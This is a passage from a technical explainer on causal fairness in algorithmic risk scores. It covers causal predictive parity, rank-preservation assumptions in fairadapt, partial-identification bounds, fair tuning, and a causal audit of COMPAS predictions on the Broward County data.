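Zhang and Bareinboim's direct, indirect and spurious effects are also identifiable, meaning that the data and the assumptions of the standard fairness model determine them uniquely. Plečko and Bareinboim prove this in their Proposition 4, which does not cover the two terms of the predictive-parity gap. Without confounders, the direct effect on the outcome is

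Σ [P(y | x₁, w) − P(y | x₀, w)] P(w | x₀), summing over all values w.

In the toy model with a direct effect, members of x₁ reoffend ten points more often than members of x₀ whether or not they have a conviction, so the direct effect is ten points. The formula uses the share of x₀ with each record. It does not use the record a particular member of x₁ would have had in x₀, which the causal term at a given score depends on.

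### Assuming that people keep their rank

To estimate m, analysts need a further assumption, usually quantile preservation, which holds that people keep their rank when their group changes. Plečko and Meinshausen (2019), in *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation*, built the software package fairadapt on this idea. If a woman is better educated than 60% of women, the package assigns her the education level that exceeds that of 60% of men. It then finds her salary's rank among women with her actual education and assigns her the salary with the same rank among men with her new education. It works through the variables in causal order, estimating the ranks with quantile regression forests, which predict a whole distribution of values instead of only the average.

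The insurer's model from earlier shows how this yields a causal term. Suppose an x₁ customer drives two hours more than the average for her own group, which is four hours more than the x₀ average. If hours have the same spread in both groups, the x₀ customer of equal rank drives two hours more than the x₀ average. The x₁ customer's claims are 8, one above the average of 7 for x₁ customers who drive as much as she does. x₀ customers who drive two hours more than their group's average have average claims of 3, so her claims as a member of x₀ would be one above that, or 4. The effect of membership on her is 8 − 4 = 4, which matches the causal term in the model.

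Suppose instead that changing groups reversed everyone's rank in driving hours. She would then have driven two hours less than the x₀ average, and the causal term at the group-blind score of 6 would be 10 instead of 4. If hours are spread symmetrically around each group's average, the insurer's data would be the same in both cases.

Plečko and Meinshausen acknowledge that the assumption is "not testable, not even in principle", and offer several reasons for adopting it. Matching ranks keeps people in their original order and changes their values as little as possible overall. A person's rank may reflect genes, upbringing and other influences that would have stayed the same if her sex alone had been different. They also find it hard to see how it could be fair for very successful people to lose their rank.

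Only the point about stable influences gives a reason to expect that ranks would stay the same, and how strong that reason is depends on the variable. The appeal to fairness concerns how a designer should treat people, so an auditor cannot use it to infer what would have happened to them.

De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, argues that rank preservation "can be nothing more than choice" where no experiment could test it. He describes a drug trial in which a rank-preserving model and a rank-reversing one fit the randomised data equally well. He notes that the statistician Philip Dawid called untestable counterfactuals "metaphysical" and wanted causal analysis to do without them. De Lara would keep them, because concepts such as harm and individual fairness depend on counterfactuals, but he wants analysts to state their choice.

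The choice matters less for fairadapt's original purpose, which was to adjust data so that a predictor trained on them would treat groups alike. Plečko and Meinshausen prove that the adjusted data have the same distribution in both groups even if people would not have kept their ranks, so a predictor can still achieve statistical parity. But an estimate of the causal term may be wrong in that case.

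Ranks are also ambiguous when many people share a value. In the toy model, half of x₁ and 30% of x₀ have a conviction. Rank preservation implies that three fifths of the convicted members of x₁ would also have had a conviction in x₀, but it doesn't determine which ones, so fairadapt chooses them at random. This doesn't bias the average, but it makes an individual defendant's imputed record partly random.

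Plečko and Meinshausen show some imputed records for non-white men aged 30 in the Broward County data. The package reduced one man's prior offences from 17 to 13 and another's from 20 to 11, which reversed their order. The second man also had two juvenile felonies, which the package removed. It probably ranked his prior offences relative to people with similar juvenile records, then applied that rank to people without juvenile records.

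### The simulation

Plečko and Bareinboim used fairadapt in the simulation described earlier, where the causal and spurious terms cancelled as the samples grew. X is a fair coin, and the other variables are

W₁ = X + U₁

W₂ = W₁²/4 − X/3 + U₂

Y = W₁W₂/6 + W₁ + X/2 + U_Y,

where U₁, U₂ and U_Y are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Membership of x₁ raises Y by about 1.6 on average.

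They trained the predictor with xgboost, a program that combines many small decision trees. They imputed Yₓ₀ for every member of x₁, then calculated the two terms in each of the 20 score bins.

The imputed outcomes drop out when the terms are added, so the terms would have cancelled however bad the imputation was. The cancellation shows only that the predictor came closer to predictive parity, as Proposition 1 implies. In a separate, more informative check, Plečko and Bareinboim used 50 samples of 5,000 people to compare the estimated causal term in each bin with its true value, and the two agreed closely.

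This check shows that fairadapt can recover the causal term when people keep their ranks. It does not test whether they do, because people always keep their ranks in this model. Each background factor is added to its equation, so a person with a high U₁ has a high W₁ for their group under both x₀ and x₁. De Lara points out that all models with additive noise have this property.

If we replaced the first equation with W₁ = X − U₁ for members of x₁ only, the data would have the same distribution, because a normal distribution is symmetric, and fairadapt would give the same estimates. But the true effects on individuals would differ. For a member of x₁ whose W₁ and W₂ are each two standard deviations above what the equations predict without noise, the effect of membership is 2.46 in the original model and 8.46 in the altered one. For a member two standard deviations below on both, it is 1.51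 in the original and −1.82 in the altered one. The average effect over all of x₁ is the same in both models, so checking the estimates against that average would not reveal the error either.

The mediators in the simulation are also continuous, so the check leaves open how well the method works with counts such as prior convictions.

### Bounds instead of estimates

An analyst who does not want to assume anything about ranks can report the range of values that fit the data, an approach called partial identification. For the toy model with a direct effect, we can find the range by hand. Of every 100 members of x₁, the court flags the 50 who have a conviction. As members of x₀, 30 of the 100 would have had one. Those 30 could all be among the 50 flagged people, or all among the 50 others. The share of flagged people who would still have had a conviction therefore lies between zero and 60%.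 Under x₀, people with a conviction reoffend at a rate of 60% and people without one at 20%, so m is between 20% and 44%. The same reasoning applies to defendants who are not flagged. In percentage points, the results are:

| Defendants | Gap | Causal term | Spurious term | Terms if ranks are preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10 | 26 to 50 | −40 to −16 | 26 and −16 |
| Not flagged | 10 | −14 to 10 | 0 to 24 | 10 and 0 |

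The bounds show that group membership raises reoffending by at least 26 points among flagged defendants. Among the rest, we cannot tell whether it raises or lowers reoffending. The two ranges are linked because the causal term must average 18 points across flagged and unflagged defendants. If it is 50 points for flagged defendants, it must be −14 for the others.

Rank preservation gives one end of each range, the end at which as few people as possible would have had a different record in the other group. With a yes-or-no mediator, it amounts to assuming that no one would have a conviction as a member of x₀ but not as a member of x₁. This is plausible if convictions are more common in x₁ because police patrol its neighbourhoods more heavily. It is less plausible for sex and job interviews, since the experiment by Kline and colleagues found that some companies favoured men and others favoured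 women. Changing an applicant's sex could therefore gain an interview at one company and lose one at another.

With more variables, finding the range by hand becomes impractical. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* gives an algorithm for estimating the range of any counterfactual probability when the recorded variables take a finite number of values. The analyst selects causal diagrams that fit the data and background knowledge. For each diagram, the algorithm repeatedly draws a complete model that could have produced the data, including the equations and the distribution of the background factors, and calculates the probability of interest in it. The reported interval covers the middle 95% of the results. The search is feasible because background factors with a finite number of values can represent every possibility. In a test with four yes-or-no variables,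 17 values were enough.

The paper does not calculate the causal or spurious term, but its analysis of COMPAS scores shows how informative such intervals can be. The interval for the spurious effect of race on the chance of a score above 5 runs from 23 to 28 percentage points. The interval for the spurious effect of sex runs from −13 to 15 points, so it does not determine even the direction of the effect.

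The interval for race is narrow because the diagram contains no causal path from race to the score. The spurious effect must then equal the whole difference between the groups, and that difference is observable. In Plečko and Bareinboim's model of the same data, race can influence the score through prior offences, so the spurious effect need not equal the whole difference. An interval can therefore look precise because of an assumption that other researchers would reject.

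A 95% interval of this kind also differs from an ordinary confidence interval, which shrinks towards the true value as data accumulate. It depends partly on how often the program draws each kind of model, and more data cannot correct that where several models fit the data equally well. In the two-coin example, a program that mostly drew models like A would report a causal term near zero even if B were true. The paper suggests using the smallest and largest results to approximate the worst case. For a score of 1 in the same example, that range would be 0 to 1, so the data would only rule out a negative effect.

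### Small bins and scores that only one group receives

Even if the assumption about ranks is correct, some scores have too few people for a reliable estimate. With 25 members of x₁ at a score, sampling error alone could create or hide the ten-point gap in the toy model.

The problem is worst at the extremes of the scale, where one group is scarce. In a simulated sample of 1,000, each of Plečko and Bareinboim's bins holds 50 people. From their equations, we expect an efficient predictor to put only about three members of x₀ in the top bin and one or two members of x₁ in the bottom one. The causal term in the bottom bin then depends on those one or two people. Averaging over the 20 bins gives these two bins as much weight as the others, so an auditor should report the number of people from each group in each bin.

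Wider bins contain more people but mix different scores. Like a cut-off, they can show a gap even if there is none at any single score, so a small gap would remain in the simulation however large the sample.

An auditor may also be able to estimate the causal term at scores that only members of x₁ receive. In the earlier example, where group membership doubles everyone's risk, only members of x₁ with two prior convictions score 0.8. If membership doesn't change anyone's convictions, these people would have had a risk of 40% as members of x₀. The auditor can estimate that rate from members of x₀ with two convictions, who score 0.4. The causal term at 0.8 is therefore 40 points, compared with 10 and 20 points at the two scores that both groups receive. An auditor who analysed only the shared scores would leave out the people whom group membership affects most.

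She needs members of x₀ whose confounders match those of the members of x₁, whatever their scores. If x₁ includes 19-year-olds and everyone in x₀ is over 25, the data don't show how a 19-year-old would have fared under x₀. She would have to extrapolate from older defendants or leave the youngest out of the estimate.

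## Causal predictive parity: matching effects on the score to effects on the outcome

An auditor can estimate the average effects of group membership on outcomes and scores without assuming that people keep their rank. Plečko and Bareinboim use these average effects to define a second criterion, causal predictive parity.

Because the spurious term in the decomposition has to offset the causal term, they conclude that the designer must build a score that "reflects the causal effect of X on Y". Causal predictive parity therefore requires group membership to affect the score exactly as much as it affects the outcome.

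### The definition

Definition 5 in their paper covers two kinds of comparison. One compares the same people, G, under two conditions, C₀ and C₁. A score satisfies causal predictive parity for this comparison if

E[Y under C₁ | G] − E[Y under C₀ | G] = E[Ŷ under C₁ | G] − E[Ŷ under C₀ | G].

For the total effect, C₁ sets X to x₁, C₀ sets it to x₀, and G is everyone. In the toy model with a direct effect, being in x₁ rather than x₀ raises reoffending by 18 points, so causal predictive parity requires that it also raise the average score by 18 points. For the direct effect, C₁ sets X to x₁ but leaves everyone's mediators as they would have been under x₀.

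The other kind compares two sets of people, G₁ and G₀, under one condition:

E[Y under C | G₁] − E[Y under C | G₀] = E[Ŷ under C | G₁] − E[Ŷ under C | G₀].

The spurious effect has this form because it compares members of the two groups with X set to the same value. If age differences account for three points of the gap in reoffending, they must also account for three points of the gap in scores.

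The definition has no default comparison, so a claim that a score satisfies causal predictive parity is incomplete unless the comparison is specified. Plečko and Bareinboim usually apply the criterion to one pathway at a time. Their audit procedure, for example, requires effects on the score to equal effects on the outcome along the pathways that a court permits.

### How the two criteria are connected

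Plečko and Bareinboim leave the link between the two criteria informal, but a short derivation makes it exact. Suppose the score is calibrated in x₀, meaning that x₀ members with the score ŷ have an average outcome of ŷ. The gap at that score is then E[Y | x₁, ŷ] − ŷ. Suppose also that some x₀ members receive every score that x₁ members do, so that the gap always exists. Averaging it over the scores of x₁ members gives

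average gap = E[Y | x₁] − E[Ŷ | x₁].

Calibration in x₀ also implies that E[Y | x₀] = E[Ŷ | x₀]. Subtracting these equal quantities gives

average gap = (E[Y | x₁] − E[Y | x₀]) − (E[Ŷ | x₁] − E[Ŷ | x₀]).

Without confounders, the first bracket is the total effect of X on the outcome and the second is its total effect on the score, so a score with no gap must satisfy causal predictive parity for the total effect.

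The derivation also supports the reasoning behind the definition. The causal term, averaged in the same way, equals the effect of X on the outcome, so the average spurious term must equal the negative of the effect of X on the score. In the earlier insurer example, membership of x₁ raised the four scores by 4, 3, 5 and 0, and the corresponding spurious terms were −4, −3, −5 and 0.

Without the condition on shared scores, predictive parity can hold even when group membership affects the score but not the outcome. Suppose 30% of each group reoffends and group membership has no effect on whether anyone reoffends. A tool gives accurate scores of 0.2 or 0.4 to members of x₀ and a score of 0.9 to every member of x₁. Predictive parity holds trivially because the groups have no scores in common, yet membership of x₁ raises the average score by 0.6 without changing the reoffending rate.

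### Why neither criterion implies the other

Even with shared scores, predictive parity says little about pathways. Add to the insurer's model a feature V, such as the cost of repairing a customer's car, which is unrelated to group membership or driving hours and raises claims one for one:

W = 2X + U_W

Y = X + 1.5W + V + U_Y.

Group membership still has a direct effect of 1 and an indirect effect of 3. Now suppose the insurer ignores driving hours and uses the score 4X + V. This is the expected claim given group and repair cost, so customers with equal scores have equal expected claims in both groups. But the whole effect of 4 that group membership has on the score is direct. Two customers from different groups who drive the same hours in identical cars would receive scores four points apart, although their expected claims differ by only one.

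Adding random noise to each customer's efficient score, X + 1.5W + V, produces the reverse failure. The noise averages zero and is unrelated to everything else, so every average effect of group membership stays the same. Suppose the noise and the efficient score are normally distributed with the same variance within each group. Efficient scores average 0 in x₀, so if an x₀ customer has a noisy score of 6, we expect half of it to be noise and her claims to be 3. Efficient scores average 4 in x₁, so an x₁ customer with a noisy score of 6 is two points above average. We expect one of those points to be noise and her claims to be 5. The gap in expected claims is 2 at every noisy score, which is half the total effect.

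| Score | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient: X + 1.5W + V | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Hours ignored: 4X + V | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Efficient plus noise | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Efficient, multiplied by ten | 10 | 30 | 0 |

The last row shows that predictive parity depends only on which people share a score, whereas causal predictive parity depends on the score's units. If a tool rates people from 1 to 10, an evaluator must convert the ratings to the scale of the outcome before testing them for causal predictive parity.

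The noisy score is not calibrated in x₀, where a score of 6 goes with claims of 3. Halving the score would restore calibration but also halve the effect of group membership on the score to 2. The derivation above would then give the same gap, 4 − 2 = 2.

Even if scores are calibrated in x₀, equal effects on the score and the outcome do not imply predictive parity, because gaps at different scores can offset each other. Suppose half of each group has a trait, and people with it reoffend at a rate of 40% and people without it at 20%, in both groups. A tool correctly scores members of x₀ at 0.4 with the trait and 0.2 without it, but swaps these scores for members of x₁. The average score is 0.3 in both groups, so group membership has no average effect on either the score or the outcome. Yet members of x₁ reoffend at a rate 20 points higher than members of x₀ among people scored 0.2, and 20 points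 lower among people scored 0.4. An auditor could detect the problem by applying Definition 5 only to people with the trait, since membership of x₁ lowers their scores by 20 points without changing their outcomes.

### Efficient predictors match every pathway

In *Mind the Gap*, Plečko and Bareinboim proved that an efficient predictor has the same direct, indirect and spurious effects as the outcome. Each of these effects is a difference between two averages, such as the average outcome that members of group x₀ would have if X were set to x₁ and their mediators stayed the same. To calculate such an average, we take the expected outcome for each combination of group, confounders and mediators, and weight it by how common that combination would be. Without hidden confounding, the efficient predictor's score equals that expected outcome, so replacing outcomes with scores leaves the averages,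 and therefore the effects, unchanged.

An efficient predictor thus satisfies both criteria, but it satisfies causal predictive parity only if the record includes every confounder. Predictive parity needs no causal assumption. In the earlier population, group membership affects nothing, but members of x₁ are younger, so 38% of them reoffend, compared with 26% of x₀. If the court has no record of age, the most accurate score is 0.38 for every member of x₁ and 0.26 for every member of x₀. This score satisfies predictive parity, but changing a defendant's group would change his score by 0.12 without changing his chance of reoffending.

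The effects also stop matching when a court converts the score into a decision. In the toy model with a direct effect, members of x₀ have a risk of 20% without a conviction and 60% with one, and members of x₁ have risks of 30% and 70%. A court that flags everyone with a risk of at least 50% therefore flags exactly the people with convictions. Group membership has a direct effect of ten points on reoffending and none on the flag. Its indirect effect is eight points on reoffending and 20 on the flag, because membership of x₁ raises the conviction rate by 20 points.

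Plečko and Bareinboim call the yes-or-no decision minus the score the "margin complement". They prove that, along each pathway, the effect on the decision equals the effect on the score plus the effect on the margin complement. Here the direct effect on the decision is 10 − 10 = 0 and the indirect effect is 8 + 12 = 20.

### Matching slopes for attributes such as age

Comparing two values of X suits an attribute with two categories, but an auditor who wanted to compare every pair among 50 possible ages would need 1,225 comparisons. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (Edström, Barros and colleagues, 2026) replaces these comparisons with partial derivatives, which measure how fast the score or the expected outcome changes with one feature while the others stay fixed.

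Edström and colleagues' conditions apply at every possible record. Along a forbidden path, at least one link must have a slope of zero. Along a permitted path, the slope of each link in the prediction model must equal the corresponding slope in the real process. If the designer predicts only the outcome and uses everything else as recorded, this reduces to requiring that the score change with the last feature on the path at the same rate as the expected outcome does. They prove that, without hidden confounding, a score that meets this requirement satisfies causal predictive parity for every change in X along the path, among people with any given record.

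They then prove when a designer can remove the direct path from X while preserving the path from another feature W. Such a score exists if and only if

∂² E[Y | x, w, z] / ∂w ∂x = 0,

where z stands for the remaining features. The equation means that X and W do not interact: the effect of W on the expected outcome is the same at every value of X.

Suppose an insurer may charge for driving hours but not directly for age. If each weekly hour adds $150 to yearly claims at every age, the insurer can use a score that rises by $150 per hour and is calculated as if everyone were 40. If an hour adds $250 for a 20-year-old and $150 for a 50-year-old, no score can both ignore age and match the effect of hours on claims, because a score that ignores age rises by the same amount for both drivers.

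When an effect is indirect, the designer can also remove it by breaking its path at an earlier link. Suppose the insurer must also remove the effect of age that runs through driving hours, and that hours interact with distance from work in producing claims. It could replace each customer's recorded hours with a prediction from distance alone, then predict claims from distance and the predicted hours. This works if age and distance do not interact in determining hours, and it requires a permitted feature, here distance, from which to predict hours.

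Edström and colleagues turn the conditions into a training method called "fair tuning". They train a neural network without constraints, then retrain it with two penalties, one for slopes along forbidden paths and one for departures from the first network's slopes along permitted paths.

They tested it on simulated data in which the direct path from X was forbidden. In a linear simulation, the outcome was −X + Z + W plus noise, where X influenced W and was correlated with Z. When they penalised only the forbidden slope, the network's slopes for W and Z fell from about 1 to about 0.5, because the network was using both features as proxies for X, which had a negative effect on the outcome. When they used both penalties, increasing them brought the forbidden slope closer to zero and the permitted slopes closer to their true values. In a second simulation, the outcome was the product of X, Z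 and W plus noise, so the features interacted. In this case, larger penalties reduced the forbidden slope but did not improve the permitted ones, as the theorem predicts.

For COMPAS, they predicted reoffending among Black and white defendants. They forbade the direct effects of race, sex and age, and permitted effects through prior offences and the degree of the charge. Lower values are better in the last two columns:

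| Network | Accuracy | Size of forbidden slopes | Error in permitted slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 69% | 0.60 | 0 |
| Both penalties | 66% | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Penalty on forbidden paths only | 64% | 0.00 | 0.38 |

Preserving the permitted slopes did not lower accuracy compared with only removing the forbidden ones. Accuracy was two points higher with both penalties, but this difference is within the margin of error. However, the last column measures departures from the unconstrained network, since nobody knows the true slopes in real data. If that network misjudged the effect of prior offences, fair tuning would preserve the mistake.

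Slopes can also mislead for features with only two values. In the network with both penalties, the average slope for sex was 0.01, but switching a defendant's recorded sex changed the network's output by 0.11 on average. The curve was nearly flat at each value and steeper in between. Edström and colleagues recommend using comparisons instead of slopes for such features.

### Matching everywhere and matching on average

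Plečko and Bareinboim prove an existence theorem of their own that needs no condition on interactions. In their setup, a designer minimises the average squared error, subject to the requirement that the direct, indirect and spurious effects on the score equal those on the outcome. If a pathway is forbidden, she requires its effect on the score to be zero instead. If all three pathways are permitted, the solution is the efficient predictor, because it meets the requirements and has the smallest possible average squared error.

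When a pathway is forbidden, this theorem and the one by Edström and colleagues can seem to conflict. They do not, because Plečko and Bareinboim's requirements concern averages. Return to the insurer's original model, without V, and suppose that an hour of driving adds $150 to the claims of x₀ customers and $250 to those of x₁ customers:

Y = X + 1.5W + XW + U_Y.

Members of x₁ still drive two hours more on average. The indirect effect uses the x₁ rate of 2.5 per hour, as in the formula for statistical parity, so it is 2 × 2.5 = 5. The direct effect is 1. The insurer wants to remove the direct effect and preserve the indirect one. Since the features interact, no score can do this for every record.

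The score 1.5W + XW matches the effects on the outcome on average. Under this score, x₀ customers pay $150 per hour and x₁ customers pay $250, so the indirect effect is 5. The direct effect is zero because hours are measured from the x₀ average, so among x₀ customers the extra charges for frequent drivers cancel the reductions for infrequent ones. But a customer who drives four hours more than the x₀ average would score 6 as a member of x₀ and 10 as a member of x₁ with the same hours. One who drives four hours less would score −6 and −10. Group membership therefore directly changes almost every customer's score, even though the average direct effect is zero.

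Requiring a match at every record therefore protects individuals better, though a designer often cannot meet this requirement. Edström and colleagues acknowledge that the absence of interactions is a strong assumption, and offer the two penalties as a compromise.

Matching everywhere is also more closely tied to predictive parity. If the score and the expected outcome have the same slope in every feature, including X and the confounders, the score can differ from the efficient predictor only by a constant. Adding a constant to everyone's score does not change who shares a score, so predictive parity follows. Noise and swapped scores, which could produce a gap when only averages matched, cannot produce one here.

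If the designer removes a path, predictive parity usually fails. For example, the insurer's group-blind score preserves the slope for hours exactly but still has a gap.

### Counterfactual predictive parity

*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) defines a criterion with a similar name, counterfactual predictive parity. Its counterfactual changes the decision that follows the score, not anyone's group. Y⁰ is the outcome a person would have under a baseline decision, such as no treatment or no investigation, and the criterion requires Y⁰ to be independent of X given Ŷ.

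Coston and colleagues give the example of teachers who use a model to decide which pupils need tutoring. Every pupil who receives tutoring passes, but the sessions clash with the girls' sports practice, so only boys attend. Even if the model perfectly predicts who would fail without tutoring, all the girls it flags will fail, while some of the boys it flags will pass. The observed outcomes violate predictive parity because of the tutoring, although the score means the same thing for boys and girls.

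Coston and colleagues prove that when observed outcomes satisfy predictive parity, baseline outcomes also satisfy it only if past decisions prevented the outcome for the same net share of each group at each score. Suppose half of the defendants with a score of 7 in each group would reoffend without supervision. If supervision prevents 10 in every 100 of these defendants from reoffending in x₁ and 20 in every 100 in x₀, courts will observe rates of 40% and 30%. The observed rates differ by ten points even though the score satisfies counterfactual predictive parity. Coston and colleagues see no reason to expect the prevented shares to be equal where officials treat groups differently.

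The researchers applied the idea to more than 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Their model predicted whether another call about the same family would follow within six months if nobody investigated the first. The model seemed poorly calibrated by race when judged by recorded outcomes, because officials had investigated more of the cases involving Black families and the investigations had reduced the risk of another call. When the researchers instead estimated what would have happened without investigations, the model was well calibrated for both Black and white families. This estimate relies on the untestable assumption that the records include everything that influenced both the decision to investigate and the outcome.

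Coston and colleagues avoid counterfactuals about the protected attribute. They imagine a girl who is likely to fail because her parents and teachers gave her less support than they would have given a boy. A school that treated her as if she had always been male might deny her a tutor, even though that discrimination is why she needs one. This is a strong objection to removing the effect of sex from her score. It is a weaker objection to causal predictive parity for the total effect, which would keep that effect in the score and so identify her as needing help.

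### Comparing matched individuals

Beigang (2023), in *Causal models and algorithmic fairness*, revises predictive parity differently. He proposes testing both it and equality of error rates on groups made comparable by matching, a method from causal inference that pairs people with similar characteristics. He argues that this resolves the conflict between the two criteria, which arises from unequal outcome rates. If group membership doesn't help predict the outcome once the matched characteristics are known, perfectly matched groups have equal outcome rates.

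Honenberger, Ola and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Matching on Evaluation of Accuracy, Fairness, and Fairness Impossibility*, tried this on COMPAS. They drew 1,000 pairs of one Black and one white defendant with the same sex, age, number of prior convictions and charge. They then compared defendants who scored 5 or more with the rest:

| Difference between Black and white defendants, in percentage points | All records | Matched pairs |
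|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 22.4 | 8.4 |
| False negative rate | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Reoffending rate among those flagged | 5.1 | 2.6 |

Matching reduced all three differences but did not eliminate the conflict between the criteria. It also changed the population. Defendants without prior convictions made up 29% of all records but 51% of the matched ones, and some records appeared up to seven times. Part of the improvement may therefore come from studying different defendants.

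Matching on prior convictions also changes which effect is measured. Convictions are a mediator, so comparing people with equal convictions leaves out the effect of race that runs through convictions. Causal predictive parity for the total effect requires the score to reproduce that effect too. In the insurer example, matching customers on driving hours would leave a difference in claims of 1, which is the direct effect, but the score must match the total effect of 4.

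## Choosing permitted pathways: the procedure and its tests

Causal predictive parity applies to one comparison at a time, and Plečko and Bareinboim leave it to society and the courts to decide which comparisons it should cover. They use the term "business-necessity set" for the pathways that are allowed to carry differences between groups. The term comes from a defence in US employment law that lets an employer keep a requirement that disadvantages one group if the job demands it.

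### Three effects and one rule

The procedure starts from Zhang and Bareinboim's split of statistical parity into direct, indirect and spurious effects. Write ŷ* for the event that a person would receive the score ŷ if X were set to x₁ but the mediators stayed as they would have been under x₀. Then

direct = P(ŷ* | x₀) − P(ŷₓ₀ | x₀)

indirect = P(ŷ* | x₀) − P(ŷₓ₁ | x₀)

spurious = P(ŷₓ₁ | x₀) − P(ŷₓ₁ | x₁).

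Direct − indirect − spurious then equals P(ŷₓ₁ | x₁) − P(ŷₓ₀ | x₀), the observed difference between the groups, because everything else cancels.

The same formula decomposes the difference in outcomes when y replaces ŷ. In the toy model with a direct effect, 32% of x₀ and 50% of x₁ reoffend. If members of x₀ kept their criminal records but faced the direct effect of being in x₁, 42% would reoffend. The direct effect is therefore 42 − 32 = 10 points, the indirect effect is 42 − 50 = −8 points, and the spurious effect is zero because the model has no confounders. The total difference is 10 − (−8) = 18 points.

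Algorithm 1, which Plečko and Bareinboim call the "Business Necessity Cookbook", takes a data set, a score and a permitted set. It checks the three effects in turn, and the score fails if any check fails. If an effect is in the permitted set, the algorithm computes it for the outcome and for the score and requires the two to be equal. Otherwise, it requires the effect on the score to be zero.

Suppose a court permits only the indirect effect in the toy model, and a tool gives a score of 0.2 to people without a conviction and 0.6 to people with one. Group membership has no direct effect on the score, and its indirect effect on the score is −8 points, equal to its indirect effect on reoffending, so the tool passes. But the average score is eight points higher in x₁, which violates statistical parity, and members of x₁ reoffend ten points more often than members of x₀ with the same score, which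 violates predictive parity.

The equalities never hold exactly in real data, so Plečko and Bareinboim recommend hypothesis tests. An auditor who fails a score only when a test detects a violation will pass more scores when she has less data. She could instead fix a tolerance in advance, say two points, and pass a score only if the whole confidence interval lies within it.

### What the range from one parity to the other amounts to

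The three effects can be combined into eight possible permitted sets. Plečko and Bareinboim claim that the empty set leads to statistical parity, the full set leads to predictive parity, and the other six fall between. In their view, a designer therefore no longer faces a "false dichotomy" between the two criteria.

An identity from the previous section shows how far this is right. If a score is calibrated in x₀, and some members of x₀ receive every score that members of x₁ do, then

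difference in average scores + average predictive-parity gap = difference in outcome rates.

For a score that passes Algorithm 1 exactly, the difference in scores comes from the permitted pathways and the predictive-parity gap comes from the forbidden ones. In the toy example these are 8 and 10 points, which add up to 18. Permitting a pathway moves its contribution from the gap to the difference in scores.

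So the two parities lie at opposite ends of one scale. But the outcome rates fix the total, and when those rates differ, no permitted set makes both terms zero, so the impossibility result still holds. The procedure replaces a choice between two criteria with a choice among eight sets. That choice depends on what Plečko and Bareinboim describe as "societal consensus and legal requirements", not on the mathematics. This is still progress, because people who disagree about a risk score can argue about whether prior offences should be allowed to carry racial differences into it, which is easier to settle than the question of which parity is the true meaning of fairness.

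The ends of the scale are also less exact than the claim suggests. When no pathways are permitted, a ten-point score whose average effects are all zero has the same mean in both groups, but its distribution can still differ between them, and the auditor can rule this out only by repeating the test at every score value. When all pathways are permitted, the insurer's noisy score from the previous section would pass despite its gap of 2, and the score that ignored driving hours would fail despite having no gap. Among the scores that pass, only the most accurate one, the efficient predictor, is guaranteed to satisfy predictive parity.

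### The COMPAS audit

Plečko and Bareinboim tried the procedure on the Broward County data, with white defendants as x₀ and non-white defendants as x₁. They imagine a court that accepts differences due to age and sex but forbids the direct effect of race and its effects through mediators such as prior offences. The permitted set is therefore the confounders, Z, although the paper writes it as W at one point.

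They used fairadapt to remove the direct and indirect effects of race from the data, then made their own predictions from the adjusted data. They compared these with Northpointe's predictions. The table gives the effects in percentage points, with 95% intervals from resampling the data. The totals follow from the formula.

| Effect | Reoffending | Northpointe's prediction | Adjusted prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
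| Direct | −0.08 ± 2.59 | 6 ± 2.96 | −0.72 ± 1.11 |
| Indirect | −5.06 ± 1.24 | −7.73 ± 1.53 | −0.25 ± 1.98 |
| Spurious | −3.17 ± 1.53 | −3.75 ± 1.58 | −2.75 ± 1.22 |
| Total (direct − indirect − spurious) | 8.15 | 17.48 | 2.28 |

The direct effect describes a change from white to non-white, so a positive value means that being non-white raises the prediction. The other two rows describe the reverse change. An indirect effect of −5.06 means that reoffending would fall by about five points if defendants had the records they would have had as white people instead of those they would have had as non-white people. The formula subtracts these two rows, so negative values in them widen the gap: −0.08 + 5.06 + 3.17 = 8.15.

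Northpointe's prediction fails on the direct and indirect effects, which the imagined court forbids, because both are clearly different from zero. The adjusted prediction passes on both. Neither prediction fails on the spurious effect, because the spurious effect on each prediction does not differ significantly from the one on reoffending (p = 0.30 for Northpointe's prediction and 0.32 for the adjusted one). Northpointe's predictions are further from statistical parity than the adjusted ones and closer to predictive parity.

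The direct effect of six points is puzzling because COMPAS does not take race as an input. In this analysis, "direct" means only that the effect bypasses the recorded mediators. The effect could run through information that the tool uses but the data set lacks, or it could reflect an unrecorded confounder. Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that the predictions "clearly violate the disparate treatment doctrine", but a court would want to know how race entered the prediction, and it could not learn that from this figure.

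Whether the adjusted prediction passes depends on the imagined ruling. A real court might well consider prior offences a legitimate basis for predicting reoffending. If it permitted the indirect effect, the adjusted prediction would fail, because its indirect effect is −0.25 points, far from the −5.06 for reoffending. Northpointe's prediction would still fail on the direct effect.

### Four permitted sets, and a test on income

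To see whether the predicted range appears in practice, Plečko and Bareinboim built an adjusted predictor for each of four permitted sets: nothing, the confounders, the mediators, and both. They repeated the adjustment ten times for each set. The identity above tells us what to expect from the estimates for reoffending, if the scores pass exactly and are calibrated among white defendants:

| Permitted | Expected difference in average scores | Expected average predictive-parity gap |
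|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 8.15 |
| Confounders (age, sex) | 3.17 | 4.98 |
| Mediators (offences, charge) | 5.06 | 3.09 |
| Both | 8.23 | −0.08 |

The results followed this order for the smallest and largest permitted sets. With nothing permitted, the predictor came closest to statistical parity and had the largest predictive-parity gap. With both permitted, it was furthest from statistical parity and had the smallest gap. The other two sets fell between, though Plečko and Bareinboim found that permitting the confounders made little difference. Accuracy, again measured by how often a reoffender outscores a non-reoffender, rose as the predictive-parity gap shrank.

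The error bars show only variation between repetitions of the adjustment, which may be smaller than the variation between samples of defendants. The predictive-parity measure also averages over scores, so gaps of opposite sign can cancel out.

Plečko and Bareinboim also never tested the full set of pathways, for which they predict predictive parity. Even the widest of their four sets excludes the direct effect, though this hardly matters in these data because race has almost no direct effect on reoffending.

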